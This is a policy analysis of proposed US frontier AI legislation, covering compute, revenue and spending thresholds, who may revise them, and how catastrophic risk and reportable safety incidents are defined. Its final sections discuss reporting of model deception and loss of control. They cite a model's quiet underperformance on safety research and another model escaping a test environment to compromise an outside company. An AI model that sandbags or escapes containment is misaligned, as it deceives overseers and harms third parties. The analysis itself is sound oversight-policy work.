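A company might train a model with 3 x 10^26 operations, never sell it, and use it only to design the next one. A rule for wide use would not apply because only staff use the model, and neither would a rule based on release. Tort law would impose no liability until someone outside the company was hurt. MONITOR's approval requirement, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would also apply only at release. SAFE would require a test before the design work began, although most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment.

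The July FRONTIER Act covers this company in principle, but its framework and quarterly summaries apply only to large frontier developers. A developer is large only if it has more than $50 million in revenue over three years as well as $1 billion in AI spending, so a company that keeps its models in-house and sells nothing could spend $5 billion of investors' money and still not qualify. It would have to report critical safety incidents, and the Commerce Secretary could halt its work in an emergency, but the government would receive no routine information about what the model was doing. Dropping the revenue condition for internal-use duties would solve the problem without affecting small firms, because the spending condition already excludes them.

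Release is the last point at which anyone can act on every copy of an open-weight model at once. After the developer publishes the weights, thousands of people may have copies within a day, and nobody can recall them. Rules on use still apply to each of those people, and will work tolerably well on a bank or a hospital that builds on the model, but they will do little about an anonymous user with a rented server.

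Under the July bill, publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification, so a developer that has sold access for a year may have to issue a second report when it publishes them. But the report can come out at the same time as the weights, so an outside expert who found a serious flaw in the risk assessment would be too late to object before the release. A report due 30 days before the release would give experts that time, though it would also delay harmless models by a month. SAFE's tests and MONITOR's approval would also come in time. The objection about unpublished research does not apply here, because the developer has decided to publish.

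A water utility could buy software built on a model trained with 10^24 operations and let it control the chlorine dose for two million people. The duties on frontier developers would not apply, because the training threshold is 100 times higher. The user count would include only the dozen operators who log in, not the people who drink the water.

Imposing a duty on the developer earlier would not help much either. Nothing about the model during training showed that it would end up in a water plant, and a training threshold low enough to include it would also cover many ordinary models. The utility, however, knows what the model controls. It can limit the range of doses the software may choose, keep a manual override and have someone check the readings. A regulator could require these measures without knowing how the model was trained, and the July bill would leave states free to do so as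 long as they placed the duties on the utility.

The case for regulating use is strongest here, and none of the House duties on frontier developers would help. A rule would still need to define "in charge." The definition should clearly include software that opens the valves itself, and probably also software that only makes recommendations, if the operator approves every one without reviewing it.

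## Company size and spending as a test

Congress could also place duties on a company as a whole based on how much it earns or spends. Lawyers call this entity-based regulation. It is common in American finance and insurance, where a firm's size helps determine which rules it must follow. Drug regulators mostly approve one product at a time. That suits medicines, which stay the same after they leave the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

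### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) draw this comparison in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* and think AI developers are more like banks. Dean Ball also wrote the draft statute with the 25-million-user test, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. Their sample rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rule does not mention the properties of any model.

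They argue in part that some dangers have little to do with a particular model. A foreign government might steal a developer's secret training method and use it to build its own powerful models. A developer might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to stop a risky project. Rules about how a company handles its models would not cover any of these dangers.

Other dangers come from combining models. In one example, a developer's best model is a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing about biological weapons, and the same company has a much weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. Neither is very dangerous alone, but the agent could use the weaker model. Dozens of small models working in parallel might also do what one large model can, although each took little compute to train.

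An entity-based law also avoids defining what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and re-release their models, so the July FRONTIER Act relies on the awkward term "substantial modification" to determine which changes require another public report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a covered company to disclose at regular intervals any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems, and to report big decisions between those disclosures.

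These are good arguments for duties that cover the whole company, but weaker ones for using money to decide which companies are covered, because a law can choose companies by another test and still impose company-wide duties. The paper accepts this and suggests an intermediate step, a statute that covers every developer with at least one model trained with 10^26 operations.

The argument for a spending test is mostly practical. Training methods change every few months, while the list of companies with billion-dollar AI budgets changes slowly. Legislators without technical training can also follow that list. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. Spending on this scale is hard to hide because a company has to buy or rent chips, find electricity and pay staff, and its suppliers and investors see the bills.

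Caputo (2025) describes how regulators can track large developers through the resources they need for pretraining, but warns that this works less well if developers stop improving their models through ever larger pretraining runs. A test of total spending has less of this problem because it also counts money spent on reinforcement learning and failed experiments.

### How the House test changed

The House drafters used revenue in GAAIA's basic definition of a frontier developer, which excluded any company with gross revenue of $50 million or less. The state laws use revenue only to identify "large" frontier developers, as FPF notes. GAAIA's own large tier started at $500 million in revenue for the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call.

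Under GAAIA, a laboratory funded by investors would have had no duties as a frontier developer until it had paying customers, even if it had trained the most capable model in the world.

The July bill removed the minimum from the basic definition and added spending to the tests for the higher tiers. GAAIA's two categories became three, as the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* also describes.

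| Tier in the July FRONTIER Act | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (base tier) | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. No revenue or spending floor | Public report with each new or substantially modified model it deploys; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | The above, plus a published frontier AI framework, a yearly audit, registration and regular summaries of internal-use risk |
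| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | All of the above, plus continuing assessment by an IVO |

For both higher tiers, the developer adds up its own and its affiliates' money over the preceding 36 months. It repeats the calculation on the first day of every month, so it can change tier in any month.

The thresholds are lower than they look because they are totals over 36 months. A company reaches $1 billion in spending by averaging $333 million a year, a third of the rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule. The $50 million in revenue averages less than $17 million a year, which a company with a popular product would easily meet.

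### What counts as spending

The U.S. House text counts spending "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation." It does not limit that spending to frontier models, so a carmaker's budget for driver-assistance software would count if the carmaker also trained a frontier model. The bill counts the full amount when the company pays it, regardless of accounting treatment. For example, a $500 million payment for training chips would count in full at once, even if the company spread the cost over five years in its accounts.

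The definition contains no rule for dividing the cost of shared equipment. Suppose a developer pays $3 billion for a data center used both to train models and to answer customers' questions. Serving customers is not on the bill's list. If the developer attributes 30 percent of the cost to training, it has $900 million in AI development spending and stays out of the large tier. If it attributes 40 percent, it has $1.2 billion and falls into the large tier, provided that it meets the revenue condition.

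*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for standards of this kind, meant to reduce strategic gaming, keep the rules consistent between companies and avoid discouraging work that reduces risk. The July bill falls slightly short of the last aim because it counts spending on security and evaluation. A developer that has spent $990 million could enter the large tier by spending another $10 million on safety tests. Few companies would skip the tests for that reason, but Congress could remove the incentive by excluding security and evaluation spending. It would then have to stop companies from relabeling ordinary engineering as security.

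### California and the newest bills

The size test in California's SB 53 uses only revenue. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer with $20 million in annual sales and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would therefore be large under the July bill but not under SB 53. One that had $600 million in revenue last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years would be large only under SB 53. The July bill would displace SB 53's main duties, so this second company would no longer have to publish a safety plan.

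California's test is also slower. A company that began selling a very successful product in January could qualify under the July bill on February 1, but would not count as large in California until the following January.

The two December bills may not use company size at all. In its November announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office said the SAFE AI Act was aimed at "frontier labs" and gave no revenue or spending threshold. Schiff's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the MONITOR Act's target as the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Hashim and colleagues call MONITOR a full licensing regime for advanced models. A size test fits badly with licensing, because a model that is too dangerous to release without approval is no safer when a small company releases it. But without a size test, a start-up would have to go through the same approval process as Google.

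### Four invented firms

The results below apply the two House texts to four companies. Revenue and spending are totals for 36 months, including affiliates.

| Company | Revenue | AI spending | Largest model | GAAIA (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | $30 million | $4 billion | 2 x 10^26 | Not covered | Base tier |
| Software company | $6 billion | $8 billion | 2 x 10^26 | Large | Large |
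| Online retailer | $20 billion | $15 billion | 9 x 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Legal start-up | $5 million | $10 million | A published 2 x 10^26 model, which it fine-tuned | Not covered | Base tier or not covered |

**The research lab** has spent four times the amount needed for the large tier but does not meet the revenue condition, and the bill requires both. It therefore needs no frontier AI framework, auditor or registration. It would still have to publish a report when it deployed a model. That report must include the risk assessments the developer carried out "pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue," but the lab is not required to have a framework. Its report could therefore list the model's release date, languages and intended uses without disclosing any risk assessment.

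So the July bill only partly fixes GAAIA's mistake. Dropping the revenue condition for the whole large tier, not only for internal-use duties, would fix the rest. It would also avoid treating labs differently because of how they are funded. The bill does not define "gross revenues," and nonprofits normally record donations as revenue, so a lab funded by donations could count as large while an otherwise identical lab funded by investors would not.

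**The software company** is large but not very large, because its spending over the last three years is $2 billion short of the $10 billion threshold. If it spent $1.5 billion, $2.5 billion and $4 billion in those years and keeps spending at the latest rate, its three-year total would grow by about $208 million a month, because each new month adds about $333 million and $125 million from the oldest year drops out. The company would pass $10 billion in the tenth month and then have 90 days to hire an IVO, or longer if the licensing system was still new.

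**The online retailer** is richer than the other three combined, but it has no duties under the July bill because none of its models exceeds 10^26 operations. This is the clearest difference between the bill and the Carnegie paper. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover the retailer based on its spending if enough of the $15 billion went to general-purpose AI. The July bill uses money only to sort companies that have already met the compute test.

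Such a retailer is plausible, given Anthropic's training totals for 2026. It would move directly into the very large tier on the day it started a training run that it intended to take past 10^26.

**The legal start-up** is covered only if adding a little fine-tuning to someone else's frontier model counts as training one, which is unsettled. The reading that better fits the text is that it does not, which would leave the start-up uncovered. On the other reading, the start-up would be in the base tier. It would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, a tenth of everything it had spent on AI in three years.

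GAAIA's revenue floor protected this start-up, and the July bill removed that floor to cover the research lab. A spending floor could exempt the start-up and still cover the lab. Training a model from scratch with 10^26 operations costs around $140 million at current prices, so a $100 million floor for the base tier would cover almost everyone who had done that and exempt every small firm that only adapts published models. Congress would have to let the floor fall as computing gets cheaper.

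### Dangerous models from small firms

The main weakness of a size test is that a small company can build something dangerous, and better training methods keep making that cheaper.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede most of this. They write that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, regulating the biggest developers will still be necessary but may no longer be adequate, and that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the rest. Where a few smaller firms produce one kind of risky system, Congress could write a separate entity-based law for them. Otherwise, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models. They doubt that strict controls on possessing and using powerful models would work without close international cooperation, and they consider such controls a serious risk to personal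 liberty.

Their reply is reasonable if new dangers usually appear first at the companies that spend the most. The government would then learn of a danger from a large developer and have some time to prepare before cheaper models posed the same danger. The warning might be short in cybersecurity, where open models have trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on one of AISI's older tests. Seven months is enough time to patch many important systems, but probably not enough for Congress to pass another law.

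The reply fails when the danger starts in a small firm, such as a biology company that trains a virus-design model for $5 million. Only a capability test or a rule specific to that field would cover it. The July bill's base tier has no minimum company size, but it would still miss this model because training would use far fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Foreign developers

The July bill has no exemption for foreign companies. It covers an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce," and in American law foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries. A Chinese company that sells customers in Ohio access to a large enough model would qualify as a frontier developer.

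A foreign developer might still avoid the higher tiers. The bill counts only spending "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce," and courts usually read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce." Chips imported from the United States would count, but salaries paid in Hangzhou and electricity bought from a Chinese utility arguably would not. A foreign developer could therefore have lighter duties than a US developer with the same budget. Congress could avoid this by counting worldwide spending, as the bill already seems to do for revenue.

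Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. The Commerce Department cannot easily inspect the accounts of a private company abroad, and a developer with no American office or assets could ignore a penalty. A company that only publishes its weights may not have American customers to lose. These problems are a reason to consider duties, which the July bill does not impose, for the American cloud companies that host foreign models. They are not a reason to prefer a compute test, because a foreign developer's compute totals are also hard to check.

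An American developer could fairly complain that it has to pay for audits while a foreign competitor does not. The complaint is strongest for companies just inside the large tier, which have smaller budgets to cover the cost.

### Splitting a company

A developer might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its work among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tactics in other fields. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite veil piercing, in which a court holds owners responsible for a company they used as a shell, and the integrated enterprise test, under which labor law can treat related businesses as one employer. They also think a sham would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

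The July bill addresses the problem by counting affiliates' money too, but the drafting has gaps. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another entity "through an intermediary." The usual legal formula also includes direct control. Read literally, the bill would count a parent that owns its AI lab through a holding company but not one that owns the lab directly. A court would probably reject such an odd result, and Congress could prevent it by adding the words "directly or."

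The bill also does not define control. Suppose a cloud company owns 30 percent of a start-up and gives it $2 billion worth of free computing time. If a 30 percent stake is not control, the cloud company's costs do not count toward the start-up's total. The start-up paid nothing for the computing time, so the $2 billion may not count toward any company's total.

The most serious gap is that the bill combines affiliates' money but not the compute they use for training. One subsidiary could train a model with 6 x 10^25 operations and pass the weights to a sister company, which trains them for another 6 x 10^25, producing a frontier model at 1.2 x 10^26. But if a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10^26 operations, neither subsidiary qualifies, even though the group spends billions. Adding "together with its affiliates" to the basic definition would close this gap.

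### Protecting the largest companies

Regulation can entrench dominant companies, because many of its costs are fixed and big firms can spread them over more sales. A size test partly addresses this problem. Rep. Scott Franklin, quoted by Ripon Advance, defended the July bill by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way." Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold reduces the pressure toward market concentration and lets a short-staffed regulator focus on a few companies.

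A spending threshold exempts smaller companies but shifts the heaviest relative burden to those just reaching it. If the large-tier duties cost $5 million a year, a developer with the minimum average spending of $333 million would pay 1.5 percent of its AI budget, while one spending ten times as much would pay 0.15 percent. The leading companies also had safety plans before any law required them, so much of the work would be new only for their challengers.

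A burden of 1.5 percent is unlikely to decide which companies survive, because chip prices matter much more. Licensing could have a larger effect, because a challenger delayed for several months would lose customers as well as pay fees. Congress could ease the transition into the large tier by giving newly qualified companies more than the 90 days in the July bill, or by charging registration fees in proportion to spending. The bill requires fees that cover the cost of running the registry, but does not specify how to divide them. If ten companies split the fees equally, a developer that had just reached $1 billion in spending would pay the same amount as one that spends that much every few weeks.

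## Who may change the thresholds

The compute, revenue and spending thresholds in these bills will go out of date, so each bill also needs a rule for changing them. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) made this point to California's working group on frontier models, giving the example that better chips and algorithms can make a training compute threshold obsolete. It added that crossing "some talismanic number" seldom changes what a thing is, but that governments manage to regulate with such numbers in every other field.

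The 10^26 threshold is becoming outdated, for reasons that could justify either raising or lowering it. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass it, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If most of those 200 turn out to be harmless, that is a reason to raise it, but training is also becoming more efficient, which is a reason to lower it.

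### The July FRONTIER Act allows only increases

Under the House text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may raise the compute threshold and the revenue and spending amounts by regulation. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must review these figures, decide whether an increase is justified, and publish the decision with reasons. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and applies only to obligations that arise later. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) calls the bill's rulemaking authority "narrow."

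The Under Secretary may increase the thresholds, but no clause allows a decrease below the numbers in the statute. The Under Secretary must "set each threshold at the level" that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others. Although "set" could mean raise or lower, this requirement governs how the Under Secretary uses the power to increase the thresholds.

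The Under Secretary could probably undo an earlier increase, since agencies can normally amend or repeal their own rules, but could not set any threshold below its number in the statute. If the 10^26 threshold went up to 10^27 in 2028, a later rule could lower it to 5 x 10^26 or back to 10^26.

The criteria fit badly with this floor. They require the Under Secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency," and better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If a review in 2029 found that models trained with 2 x 10^25 operations can help a novice make a biological weapon, the criteria would support a threshold no higher than that. The Under Secretary would have no power to adopt it, but could publish the finding and wait for Congress to act.

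A power only to raise thresholds makes more sense for those set in dollars. With inflation at 3 percent a year, a $1 billion threshold would have to rise to about $1.13 billion after four years to keep the same real value. But the Under Secretary could not lower a revenue condition that was set too high from the start. The research lab with $4 billion in AI spending and $30 million in revenue would stay out of the large tier until Congress changed the law.

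The full text of Rep. Trahan's November revision will determine whether the word "increase" survives.

### Other procedures

| Law or proposal | Who proposes a change | Who decides | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.5616 (2024) | Commerce Secretary, at least every two years | Congress | Either |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy Secretary | Congress, by joint resolution | Either |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Under Secretary of Commerce | The same official | Up only |
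| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, every year | The agency, with a board's approval | Either |
| California's SB 53 | Department of Technology, every year | Legislature | Either |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Either |

A joint resolution has to pass both chambers and go to the president, like a bill, so the Hawley-Blumenthal procedure is no faster than passing a new law unless the resolution comes with special voting rules. The procedure's main advantage is that an expert department would write the proposal. According to Biometric Update, the bill would also have the department send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year, and the testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would then have regular occasions to revisit the definition,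 but no obligation to change it.

California has twice considered giving officials more power than this. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, SB 1047 would have required an agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. An earlier version of SB 53 let the state attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the concessions to the bill's opponents. The Department of Technology must instead recommend any changes to the legislature each year. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, so Congress will soon be able to consult a state's assessment of the same 10^26 threshold.

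The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that the AI Act authorizes it to make. The Act names algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons to do so. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Congress could not copy this exactly, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot veto an executive decision. Congress can overturn a regulation by joint resolution, but the president whose administration wrote it can veto the resolution.

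It is less clear who could change the thresholds in the newest bills. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office described the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes" but did not say in its announcement who would adapt it. The comparison of SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act by Hashim and colleagues does not cover threshold updates either. The question matters most for MONITOR because, under a licensing law, an official who lowers a threshold makes more companies get permission to release their models.

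### Should a threshold be able to fall?

A company can plan more easily around a threshold that can only rise. A start-up that trains models with 3 x 10^25 operations, and its investors, would know that no official could bring it under the July bill. David Sacks had a similar worry about Anthropic's draft. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., he allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies." A floor would also stop a regulator from lowering the threshold to expand its jurisdiction, or an administration from lowering it to burden a company it dislikes.

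The planning argument depends on models below the 10^26 threshold staying safe enough to leave alone, or on Congress acting in time if they don't. Anthropic's training totals make the first assumption doubtful. Congress has spent two years on these bills without passing one, which suggests it might not act in time.

In the July bill, the money tests provide much of the protection for small firms, whereas the argument about those firms is based on the assumption that the compute threshold protects them. If the compute threshold fell to 10^25, a start-up that trained a model just above that level would have only the base tier's reporting duties.

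The floor constrains only officials who want to regulate too much. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who would appoint the Under Secretary, has generally signaled skepticism of AI safety concerns. An Under Secretary who shared that view could try to raise the threshold to 10^28, which would probably exempt every model now on the market. The bill's criteria and the courts would make such an increase harder.

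The case for a threshold that can fall assumes that training will keep getting more efficient and that the level of capability that counts as dangerous will stay about the same. The evidence supports the first assumption, but the second is less certain. If banks and utilities use frontier models to fix their software, a model that could break into them in 2026 may be fairly harmless by 2029. If defenses improve as fast as training methods, the threshold could stay at 10^26. It is conceivable that defenses will keep up in cybersecurity, but this is harder to imagine for biological weapons, because vaccines and stockpiles take much longer to prepare than software patches.

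This uncertainty is a reason to let an official raise or lower the compute threshold, not to cut it now and keep cutting. The floor is easier to defend for the spending test, because inflation pushes spending up and the test is mainly meant to spare smaller companies.

### What the courts would allow

The Constitution does not require Congress to choose a one-way power. Congress can leave details to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The phrase comes from *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president raise or lower tariffs by up to half to offset differences in production costs between the United States and other countries. The Court has not struck down a law for lacking such a principle since the 1930s. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy program and declined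 to require a numerical cap on what the agency could collect.

The July bill calls for covering whoever presents catastrophic risk, which it defines by deaths and dollars. That instruction would very likely be enough to support a power to lower the threshold as well. Some justices want a stricter rule, but Congress could reduce the legal risk by adding limits, such as a minimum of 10^25 and a maximum of 10^27.

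The Under Secretary would have to use notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must respond to the important comments when it publishes the final rule and its reasons. For a contested rule, this often takes a year or more. With the bill's 180-day wait, the total is about 18 months. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of almost 15 in that time. An official who wanted the new threshold to be right when it took effect would have to base it on a forecast, which is harder to defend in court than a measurement.

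A company that objects to the final rule can sue. The court asks whether the statute gives the agency the power it used and whether the agency reasoned sensibly from the evidence. For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still respect an agency's choices where Congress has clearly given it discretion.

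Under the July bill, an Under Secretary who raised the threshold to 3 x 10^26 would therefore mostly have to defend the evidence and reasoning behind the change. One who relied on the word "set" to lower it to 3 x 10^25 would probably lose a court challenge over the statute's meaning. Bullock gives a similar warning about GAAIA's audit provisions. He would rather have Congress write a clear power into the statute, since courts have been skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. For thresholds, Congress could do this by changing "increase" to "increase or decrease."

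### A schedule, a formula or a list of names

Congress could also write a schedule of future thresholds into the law. This would involve no delegation and leave no agency rule to challenge, and companies could see their obligations years ahead. But errors compound. If the schedule divides the threshold by three each year while efficiency improves sixfold, the threshold is twice as high as it should be after one year, four times after two and sixteen times after four. If Congress guesses too high a rate, the threshold becomes too low just as quickly. A schedule is therefore reasonable for perhaps two years, especially if it stops at a fixed minimum that spares small developers.

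A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run, the rule that Kumar and Manning examined, would update automatically. An official would only have to collect the figures and divide, which leaves little discretion for a court to examine. But a single very large run could distort the result. Suppose the largest runs of the five leading developers are 15, 3, 2, 2 and 1, in units of 10^26 operations. A tenth of the largest is 1.5 x 10^26, which leaves out the fifth developer, while a tenth of the median is 2 x 10^25, which covers all five.

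Using the median keeps a single outlier from skewing the threshold, but the threshold still would not cover cheaper models that gain a dangerous capability. The Center for Data Innovation instead wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, in consultation with companies, and update it regularly. That definition could cover the cheaper models, but CAISI would choose what to measure as well as where to set the threshold, and most of the risks have no agreed test.

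Under designation, an official names a particular model or developer, and the company can contest the decision. The EU can already do this for models below its compute threshold. The closest American precedent is in finance, where Congress let a council of regulators place individual non-bank companies under Federal Reserve supervision after the 2008 crisis. A company could ask for a hearing and go to court, and the council had to reconsider each designation every year. The council designated four companies. MetLife sued and won in 2016, partly because the council had not considered the costs, and by the end of 2018 no designations were left.

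An AI regulator would face opponents with just as much money for lawyers and would have less time, because other models could match the one in dispute before a year of hearings ended. Congress could require basic duties, such as testing and incident reporting, to start when the company receives notice and continue while it appeals. More burdensome duties could wait for the final decision.

The right to contest a designation is worth keeping despite the delay. In June, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5, which in practice meant that Anthropic had to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objects that the government relied on powers never designed for AI and gave the company no due process. A designation procedure would have required the government to give its reasons and hear Anthropic's reply. It could also cover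 one dangerous model trained with 10^24 operations without lowering the threshold for every other developer, provided that someone had tested the model and found the danger.

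## Catastrophic risk and the incidents that must be reported

Much of what the July FRONTIER Act requires of a covered company depends on two definitions. The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what a developer must assess and what could justify an emergency order to stop a model, and the definition of "critical safety incident" determines which events the developer must report.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

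The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, gives these thresholds as "50+" and "$1B+", but the bill's wording for both is "more than", so a risk to exactly 50 people does not meet the casualty threshold.

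The bill counts deaths and serious injuries together. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would meet the threshold. One that killed 40 and destroyed $900 million of property would not, because the bill has no rule for combining casualties with property damage. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

The bill does not define "foreseeable" or "material" or attach a probability to either. If a developer estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that its model would help someone kill 10,000 people, it could call that risk too small to be material. By comparison, American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about one in ten thousand a year.

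The harm must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

- gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or a user.

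This list covers accidents poorly. Suppose a hospital chain lets a frontier model set drug doses, and one faulty update kills 60 patients overnight. Nobody built a weapon, the model didn't evade anyone's control, and a dosing error doesn't involve the state of mind required for murder. The risk of such an accident seems to fall outside the definition, even though more than 50 people could die. The families could still sue for negligence.

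The bill excludes some risks, including those from lawful activity of the federal government and those from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The second exclusion adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

The more important exclusion is for public information, which someone could find "in a substantially similar form" in a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's foundation model gives the same answer. The exclusion would probably also not cover a workable plan that a model put together from public facts in dozens of papers, because the plan itself is not public.

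The weapons clause is looser because it covers help "that is not publicly available" without mentioning foundation models. A developer could therefore argue that a free open-weight model has already made the help public. The exclusion suggests that the sponsors would reject this argument, and Congress could rule it out by using the same wording in the clause and the exclusion.

### The four triggers

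| Critical safety incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Yes |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | No |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

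The reporting trigger for model weights is the clearest. An employee who opens the weight files without permission causes a reportable incident, even if no copy leaves the company. Stealing a secret training method would not count.

The harm trigger is narrow. If an attack that could have killed thousands kills 12, the catastrophic risk arguably never materialized, because the term means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

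The bill does not define loss of control. The term could cover any case in which a model acts outside the limits its developer set, such as by leaving a test environment, or only cases in which the developer can no longer stop the model. Either way, the reporting requirement covers unreleased models, because a developer's report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The incident definition also does not limit loss of control to "a deployed model," the phrase used in the bill's section on state laws.

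The requirement to report deception excludes behavior during "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior," so a developer can test for deception without reporting every instance it elicits. Deception during another kind of test, such as a hacking exercise, would still count. GPT-6 Astra's quiet underperformance on safety research tasks is harder to classify because holding back on a task may not amount to subverting controls, and OpenAI could dispute that the behavior demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

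### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The July bill would require every frontier developer, including those in the base tier, to report critical safety incidents. Reports would go to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security through a confidential channel that members of the public could also use.

The 72 hours start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If engineers notice strange network traffic on Monday and trace it to a model on Thursday, the report is probably due on Sunday. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

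A report must include the date of the incident and information about it, but the bill specifies only that this information must cover why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation. Until then, a developer could arguably comply without explaining the cause. The developer also has no duty to warn the organization whose systems its model entered.

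| Proposal | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIA (June) | Frontier developers, which under GAAIA have more than $50 million in revenue | CAISI | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (June) | Developers of models the Commerce Department selects | Commerce Secretary | 7 days after discovery |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | All frontier developers | Under Secretary of Commerce, plus law enforcement in the most urgent cases | 72 hours, or 24 hours for law enforcement |
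| SAFE AI Act (November announcement) | "Frontier labs" | Not specified | Not specified |

GAAIA's deadlines matched California's, according to FPF, and the July bill switched to the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois already used. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's short *AI Incident Reporting Act* would create a reporting duty without the FRONTIER Act's other provisions.

Trahan's November revision would fill two gaps in the July text by also requiring developers to report near misses and incidents they should have known about. If a model tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it, the July text probably requires no report, although the attempt reveals almost as much about the model as a successful escape would. The July text's 72-hour deadline also depends on what the developer has learned, so a company that ignored its security alerts for a month could say that the 72 hours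 had never started. A "should have known" rule would hold the company to what a careful developer would have noticed.

Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced that the SAFE AI Act would require incident reporting but did not say what would trigger a report. Schiff's MONITOR Act is mainly about approval before release. The independent monitors that Schiff favored in September could tell the government about an incident that a company wanted to keep quiet, whereas a reporting deadline cannot guarantee that the company would disclose it.

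### Applying the definitions to the 2026 break-outs

Nobody has reported deaths or damage near the bill's thresholds in this year's break-outs, so the harm trigger would not apply. Whether the bill would have required a report depends mostly on what "loss of control" means.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026). If OpenAI trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have had to report the incident under the broad reading of loss of control. Under the narrow reading, the duty to report would depend on whether OpenAI could have stopped the model at any time.

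OpenAI published its account of the break-in five days after Hugging Face did. Even if OpenAI had learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face's account, the bill would have required a report to the government two days before OpenAI published its own.

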